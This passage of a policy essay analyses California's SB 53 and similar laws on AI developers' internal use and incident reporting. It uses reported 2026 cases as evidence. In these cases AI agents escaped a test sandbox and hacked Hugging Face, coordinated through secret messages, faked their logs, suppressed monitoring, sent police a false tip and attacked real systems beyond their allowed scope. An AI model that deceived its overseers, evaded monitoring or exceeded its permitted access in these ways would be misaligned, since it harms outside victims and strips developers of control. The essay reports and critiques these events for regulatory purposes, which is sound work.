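| September | Release | The transparency report | The same report, followed by a third summary |

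The state therefore waits almost two months to hear about the internal use and almost three to hear about the new tools. Even then, it may not learn that this model exists, because the law doesn't require a summary to list the models in use. The public doesn't hear about the model until September. If the company cancels the release in August, SB 53 never requires it to tell the public about the model.

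The company also need not mention in its September report that staff had used the model for seven months. Large developers must summarise the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, and one could read that requirement to include assessments of internal use. But late amendments to the bill removed those assessments from public disclosure, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. A company would therefore have good grounds for leaving them out.

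The public can't get the summaries by other means either. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual report the state must publish from 2027 covers incidents rather than internal use.

### What counts as "extensive" use

Kwon and Casper examined these laws as they stood in January 2026. Their criticism of unclear scope is mostly about the word "extensively", which SB 53 doesn't define. The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its work.

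Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, which is extensive use on any reading. It would be harder to classify a case in which five researchers let an unreleased model run experiments on the main cluster for two weeks. Few people would be using the model, and only briefly, but it could do a great deal of damage.

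The gap left by the word "extensively" is somewhat narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the word appears in only one of SB 53's duties. The framework and the summaries must cover catastrophic risks from any internal use, however limited. A company that calls its internal use limited can avoid only the review before that use begins. It could define the word in its framework and would then have to follow that definition, but SB 53 doesn't require the definition to be precise.

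### Changes between reports

Companies usually release AI products in distinct versions, partly because customers need them to stay compatible with other software. Kwon and Casper point out that companies are under much less pressure to do this with internal models. Engineers can retrain a model on the company's code every day, connect it to other AI systems, or copy it into several variants that develop separately. Companies also use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request.

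An assessment can therefore go out of date within weeks, through the same build-up of small changes that Kwon and Casper criticise in the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires the framework to explain when the company considers a model "substantially modified". Kwon and Casper treat this as a partial remedy, weakened because companies write the criteria themselves. The requirement helps even less with internal use, because the criteria determine when a company must publish a new transparency report, and it must do so only when it deploys the model. A company could decide that the April tools were a substantial modification and still not have to publish anything until September.

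A company can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the state in writing. The law sets no maximum interval and doesn't require the state's approval.

### What the state can't check

The summaries don't have to contain the underlying test data. Suppose a company runs 200 trials to see whether its model will switch off its monitoring software, and the model does so in six of them. The company could summarise this as a low risk without giving the 3% rate, the number of trials or how hard the testers tried to provoke the behaviour. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An official who sees only the summary would have little reason to suspect a problem.

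Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work inside the plants, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans and results before and during testing. They also describe a circular problem. A regulator needs to know how much compute a company used for training to tell whether a law covers the company, but may have no power to demand that information until it knows that the law applies.

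California doesn't require developers to register, so outsiders depend on estimates. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, since developers often don't publish their training compute.

That leaves employees as the main independent source of information. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger to the public, even if the company has broken no rule, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this group, and the California State Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from it. An engineer who only uses the model to write code can still rely on California's general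 whistleblower law to report a violation. That law helps less if the engineer has seen something dangerous but apparently legal, such as giving a poorly tested model more permissions.

### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

Two other states have copied much of SB 53, while a bill in Congress takes a different approach.

| Law | In force | Reports on internal use | Registration | Outside check |
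|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Every three months by default | No | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Every three months by default | Every two years | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Every three months by default | Every year | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Federal bill | Proposed | Code, data and models on request | No | Government evaluation |

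New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces that version, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the current act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53. Like SB 53, it does not define "extensively".

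New York can correct such omissions more easily than California, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the office may add reporting or publication duties, so it could perhaps ask for test data without new legislation. The office will also learn from registration which companies it supervises, though not which models they use internally. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, which is a serious omission for activity that only employees can see.

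Illinois went further when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor unredacted versions of what the company publishes and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The audit covers the whole section containing the duties on internal use, so the auditor could probably ask for the 200 trials behind a reassuring summary. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company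 with a weak framework could pass without showing that its model is safe.

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced the day California enacted SB 53, would give officials far more information. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on request. Kwon and Casper think this duty arguably covers a company that uses a frontier model only for its own research. The bill's ban is narrower, because it would only prohibit a developer that doesn't comply from deploying a model, which the bill defines as releasing it or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

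If a company used its model only internally, the government would therefore have no release to block. The company would still be violating its duty to participate, but the department couldn't ask for the weights of a model it didn't know about. Kwon and Casper expect such a violation to be discovered only through a whistleblower or an eventual release. Regulators could learn more about internal use from California's thin but regular summaries than through the federal bill's broad powers, because companies have to send the summaries without being asked.

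### Should reports follow the calendar?

The case for periodic reporting is strongest for models that companies never release, since a report tied to release would never be due. Periodic reporting also helps with models that do their riskiest work before release. If most duties begin at release, a company has one more reason to keep a powerful model internal.

With periodic reports, companies also don't have to determine when internal use starts, which was unclear for Claude Opus 4.6. In a quarterly report, a company can describe the risks of whatever models its staff are using at the time. Officials also get a record of ordinary operations, which could help them judge a later incident.

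Quarterly summaries are bad at catching sudden changes, such as the new tools in April. Kwon and Casper discuss rules that would apply when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with fewer safeguards. These conditions track the danger well, but regulators would struggle to verify them. A limit on the total computing power a model uses while working would be easier to verify, though a model can use a lot of computing power on harmless tasks. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the quarterly summaries and also require a short notice whenever a company grants a model one of a few listed permissions, such as permission to start training runs.

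Companies reasonably object that a full account of internal use could reveal trade secrets, such as how they train their next model. A state office that collected these accounts from every large developer would also be an attractive target for spies. SB 53 addresses these risks by requiring little information and restricting access to officials who need it. Illinois has a better solution, at least for audits. A company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking, so an outsider can check the evidence without the state storing it.

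The objection about research freedom has less force against SB 53, because a company doesn't need permission under the law to start an experiment and can summarise a quarter's assessments together. Kwon and Casper warn that broad rules on internal use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Their objection would be much stronger if a regulator had to approve each new internal use, since researchers may change a model several times a day.

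Like capability triggers, periodic reporting may weaken the incentive to test, because SB 53 requires a company to summarize only "any assessment" it has made of internal risks. The company's framework limits this problem, because it must explain how the company assesses those risks and the company must follow it, but the company decides how much to promise. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty for a violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Minimum tests set by the state would be a more direct remedy than larger fines, which could lead companies to promise even less.

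### The first year

The state has built the reporting system, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which it describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page doesn't give the number of summaries received or name the companies that sent them. The office could publish a total and still keep the contents of each summary confidential.

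In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but verifies what they claim. Almost a year after the law took effect, the guide still treats some basic matters as California's to decide, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. It also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would happen largely through internal use.

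AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, argues that transparency isn't enough. These positions are compatible, and events in 2026 moved California towards ARI's. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

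On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists mandatory independent checks and auditors placed inside companies among the ideas agencies had to consider. California had also just passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

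The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and could limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to be more open about automated AI research.

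In the example above, an independent tester could then examine the model in January, before any employee used it for work. But the recommendations are not law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless legislators pass them as urgent by a two-thirds vote.

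## The break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test

SB 53's duty to report incidents had been in force for about six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. State officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in. The public learned of it because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI then chose to explain it.

### The test and the escape

In early summer 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that the test would measure their real ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet.

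They got online anyway through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

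In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

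OpenAI limited this investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security failures went, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests weeks earlier.

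### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply each to the break-in and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

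| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No, the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
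| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Disputed |

Whether an incident of the third kind is reportable depends largely on the harm it causes. Hundreds of agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them and attacked a real company. This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, and it would have been reportable if it had injured even one person.

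SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, which limits its use as an early warning. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already been harmed. If agents had been inside a hospital's systems and hadn't yet hurt anyone, the developer's duty to call the authorities would have depended on whether the incident was of the fourth kind.

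The fourth kind requires no injury, but it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The manner in which it happened demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the first condition might be met, but that the agents might only have used every available means to solve the task. METR later found that agents faked their logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

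The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Breaking into a model-sharing site for information about a test is weak evidence that the same agents would attack a power grid, so a developer could reasonably argue that the condition wasn't met.

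The state agreed that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". It's unclear which condition he thought was not met, and he spoke before METR published its evidence about the logs.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the conditions are in the wrong order. A developer has to know whether its agents were deceptive, and how much danger they revealed, before it can tell whether it must report. Finding that out often takes an investigation, and one purpose of a report is to let officials start one.

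### The exception for evaluations

The statute's exception for evaluations covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against set targets, so the exception probably didn't apply. Press accounts describe a broader exception. KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local describes the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

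A qualifying test might give an agent an easy way to turn off its monitoring software, to see whether the agent does so and then lies about it. Exempting such tests makes sense because a developer would otherwise have to consider filing a report each time its researchers provoked the behaviour they were looking for. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test is designed to make models get around security controls, but that argument is weak because the provision concerns the developer's own controls, which OpenAI didn't want the agents to defeat.

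The exception also applies only to the fourth kind of incident. If an agent injures someone during a test, the developer has to report it, whatever the test was for. A broader exception would be a serious loophole, because companies do some of their most dangerous work in evaluations, with unreleased models and fewer safeguards.

A more recent disclosure may come closer to the fourth kind. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI admitted in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception would not apply, and only the condition about catastrophic risk would be in dispute. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

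Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information. A report to Cal OES has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include the details Arnold and Llerena say they would want to know about the break-in, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, as any member of the public can, but Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public.

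### Release, configuration, permissions or harm

OpenAI named two models in its account, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Because only the second is described as pre-release, the wording suggests that Sol had already reached some outside users by July. The number of users is uncertain because, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Even a limited release would normally count as deployment under SB 53.

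Oversight triggered by a model's release would therefore have missed the more capable model, though it might have covered Sol. But a release report on Sol would have described the version customers get, with production safeguards, while the agents in the test ran without them. Readers would have learned little from it about how Sol behaves without those safeguards, in a group of hundreds of agents, in a flawed sandbox.

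The test configuration explains more of what happened. Switching off the filters was a reasonable way to find out what the models could do, but it removed one layer of protection and left OpenAI dependent on the sandbox and its monitoring, both of which failed. SB 53 imposes no specific duty on a developer that runs a model with its filters off, beyond what the developer has promised in its own framework.

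A rule requiring companies to notify the state when they grant a listed permission, such as internet access, would not have applied here, because OpenAI never gave the agents permission to use the internet. The rule would also have to cover access that agents obtain for themselves. Even then, it would work only if the company noticed, and OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim.

No report was due because of the harm threshold. Lowering that threshold would have given the state a report after the attack but wouldn't have kept the agents in the sandbox. A rule meant to prevent a similar break-in would have to apply earlier, for example by requiring stronger isolation and constant human monitoring whenever a developer tests a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off.

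KQED compares SB 53 with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose what happened. If the agents had taken customers' personal data, Hugging Face might have had to notify people that it had been hacked, but SB 53 still would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agents were responsible.

### Proposals to change the reporting rule

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that, under the request, developers would have to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

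This would fix part of the problem, since it would apply before release and without requiring an injury. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct capable of both bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face meets this definition. An agent that takes over a public website without reading anything private might not, and neither would one that attacks its own developer. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator-level access to critical systems.

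OpenAI's proposal could also raise costs for its competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, argues that the extra staff and monitoring could become a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI reports that better security for training and evaluation has required a lot of engineering work and computing power and has delayed its research. A year earlier, it had warned the governor that young companies often can't absorb the costs of regulation. This objection is fairly weak as long as SB 53 covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, because companies that can afford to train such models can probably also afford the monitoring. It would be stronger if legislators extended the duties to smaller models.

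Arnold and Llerena want developers to report a much wider range of events. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody. But most reports could be short and not especially urgent. A company dealing with an attack might send a brief notice and follow it with details once it had contained the problem. The authorities would have the power to investigate, and to revise the list of reportable events as they learned which ones mattered.

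In response to such demands, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". That is sensible. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, a state office for AI incidents doesn't need a report, because the theft reveals nothing about the company's models. But neither proposal would cover every incident of that kind. The break-in is easy to distinguish from an ordinary data theft because the company's own models carried it out.

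The volume of reports is a better reason for caution. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state office could handle that many one-page reports, but the total across the industry could be far higher. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, refers to reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If companies had to report any "unexpected" behaviour, officials might receive so many trivial reports that they overlooked the serious ones. A reasonable rule would require companies to report each case in which a model gets into an outsider's system without permission, and let them report minor anomalies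 as totals every few months.

### Would the vetoed bill have applied?

Before SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

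The final text of SB 1047 partly supports him. The bill would have required developers to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something other than what its user had requested, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. It could count without any injury or deception. The agents' attack on Hugging Face fits the first description, and the failure of the sandbox fits the second.

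But SB 1047 still required a report only if the incident increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed this, much as it could dispute SB 53's condition about catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, SB 1047 covered only very large models, and it also required that they cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener's claim is plausible, and a report would have been more likely under SB 1047 than under SB 53, but it wouldn't have been certain.

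| Rule or proposal | Does it cover the break-in? | Does it cover an agent that defaces a public website? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's request | Yes | Probably not, if nothing confidential is at risk |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes, as a failure of control |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Only if it shows a higher risk of critical harm |

It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down fully. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and they might have asked how secure the sandbox was. However, the developer would not have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm until it wanted to use the model for something beyond training and evaluation, and OpenAI's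 agents escaped during an evaluation.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time for an amendment. Newsom's administration proposed tougher measures in November, but they are still only recommendations.

Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of the rule at issue. The yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so legislators would have to update the definition of a critical safety incident on their own initiative.

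### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the title page does not cite.

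The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct and doesn't depend on what the company told anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, putting critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The complaint argues that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from an AI company's unsafe experiments.

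The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real damage, but broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. These allegations fall under the Unfair Competition Law, though they overlap with the nuisance claim. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state treats the inadequate safeguards as both a nuisance and a violation of consumer protection law.

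Neither law requires a release, an audience, a particular amount of training compute or 50 casualties. The claim about misleading statements does require the company to have said something, so a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground. SB 53 helps indirectly because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the state can compare with what they did.

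OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the break-in the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Other developers have disclosed similar events, and the advocacy groups' lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI. But competitors having the same problem doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about how well it controlled its tests. It may matter more to the nuisance claim, where a court could consider whether OpenAI was less careful than other companies doing the same work.

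### What a lawsuit can and can't replace

The main advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict the incident. In SB 53, legislators tried to list the events that matter and left out the first major one. Nuisance law has no such list, and a court can fit its order to what went wrong. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. If the court agrees, it could require better isolation and monitoring, which a reporting rule would not.

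Criminal law fits this case less well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But that law mostly covers intentional access to computers, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

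A lawsuit is a slow way to get information. California filed its case four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Bonta had already used subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The lawsuit may give the state more of OpenAI's records, but the company can contest each demand, and any order will bind only OpenAI.

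Lawsuits also depend on someone finding out what happened. Hugging Face was able to detect the attack and willing to announce it. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, but the public didn't learn they were responsible until Reuters reported it months later. A small organisation might never discover that an AI agent had been in its systems, or might blame an ordinary criminal.

The state's argument supports earlier reporting. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. To prove this, the state needs records of what OpenAI saw in May and June, which METR agreed not to investigate. If SB 53 had required developers to report escapes that hurt nobody, California might have had some of those records before the agents reached Hugging Face.

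## Agents that act on other people's systems

On 18 July 2026, two days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. It was a much smaller model, on sale since October 2025, and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In an automated test by Anthropic, Claude made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, asked the police to get in touch, and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a suspect, and Claude left the name and contact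 fields empty.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, fill in personal data or send anything destructive. Anthropic had not told Claude not to use forms.

The tip ended up in the website's spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a strict deadline for telling the police would have shortened it only slightly. The GDPR, for example, gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator once they know of a data breach, and the same deadline here would have saved about six days out of 81.

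Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip along with other cases from recent months. In some, Claude ran commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, or reached data that its owner had put behind a fee or an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. At least one case happened during ordinary work rather than a test. Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

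Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and says it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has built tools that blocked every case in the report in its tests, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is also changing how it trains its models.

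The tip would not have set off most of the triggers in existing laws. Customers had been using Haiku 4.5 for nine months, so a release report would have come too early to mention the tip. Rules for frontier models are not aimed at Anthropic's small Haiku models, and the tip fell far below SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident. Nobody at the police department read the tip until Anthropic told them to look for it. If a detective had read it in July, a label identifying the sender as an AI would have been useful, but preventing the agent from sending the tip would have been better.

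### Misconfigured tests and model misbehaviour

It is unclear how much the model is to blame for this. Anthropic had run an agent on live websites with incomplete instructions, and it thinks Claude was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The same question arises, with much more at stake, for the four break-ins Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

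All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by one outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers' versions have.

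| Case | What the people running it did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Left the internet open by mistake | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | The same | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
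| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test | Gave it internet access on purpose | Went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now thinks instead that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

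The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the information it saw and watched what it did next. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

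Better instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might not have stopped Mythos 5. A working barrier between the tests and the internet would have prevented all four break-ins, as Anthropic says. This makes isolation the more useful requirement for a regulator, since an inspector can test whether a computer reaches the internet much more easily than whether a model reasons honestly.

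The UK case is harder to attribute to a technical mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its test to the internet, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

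Other developers have had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing. In May, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Verge's account. Google says the model stopped each time. OpenAI's agents hijacked the German website in the same month.

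These events can be hard to find, even for a company that is looking for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a set that included the fourth break-in. It then scanned 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further case as serious as the four. It published these results on 9 September and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later.

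### Agents that work for customers

Most agents that act on outsiders' systems will belong to customers rather than AI developers. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Suppose one of these agents misunderstands its user and emails her landlord to end her lease. The landlord sees the output, but the user may lose her home. If the agent buys her the wrong flight, the airline's computer can process the order without anyone reading it, and she loses the fare. Article 50's duty to disclose AI would again probably cover only the email, and the notice would go to the landlord, who has less to lose than the user.

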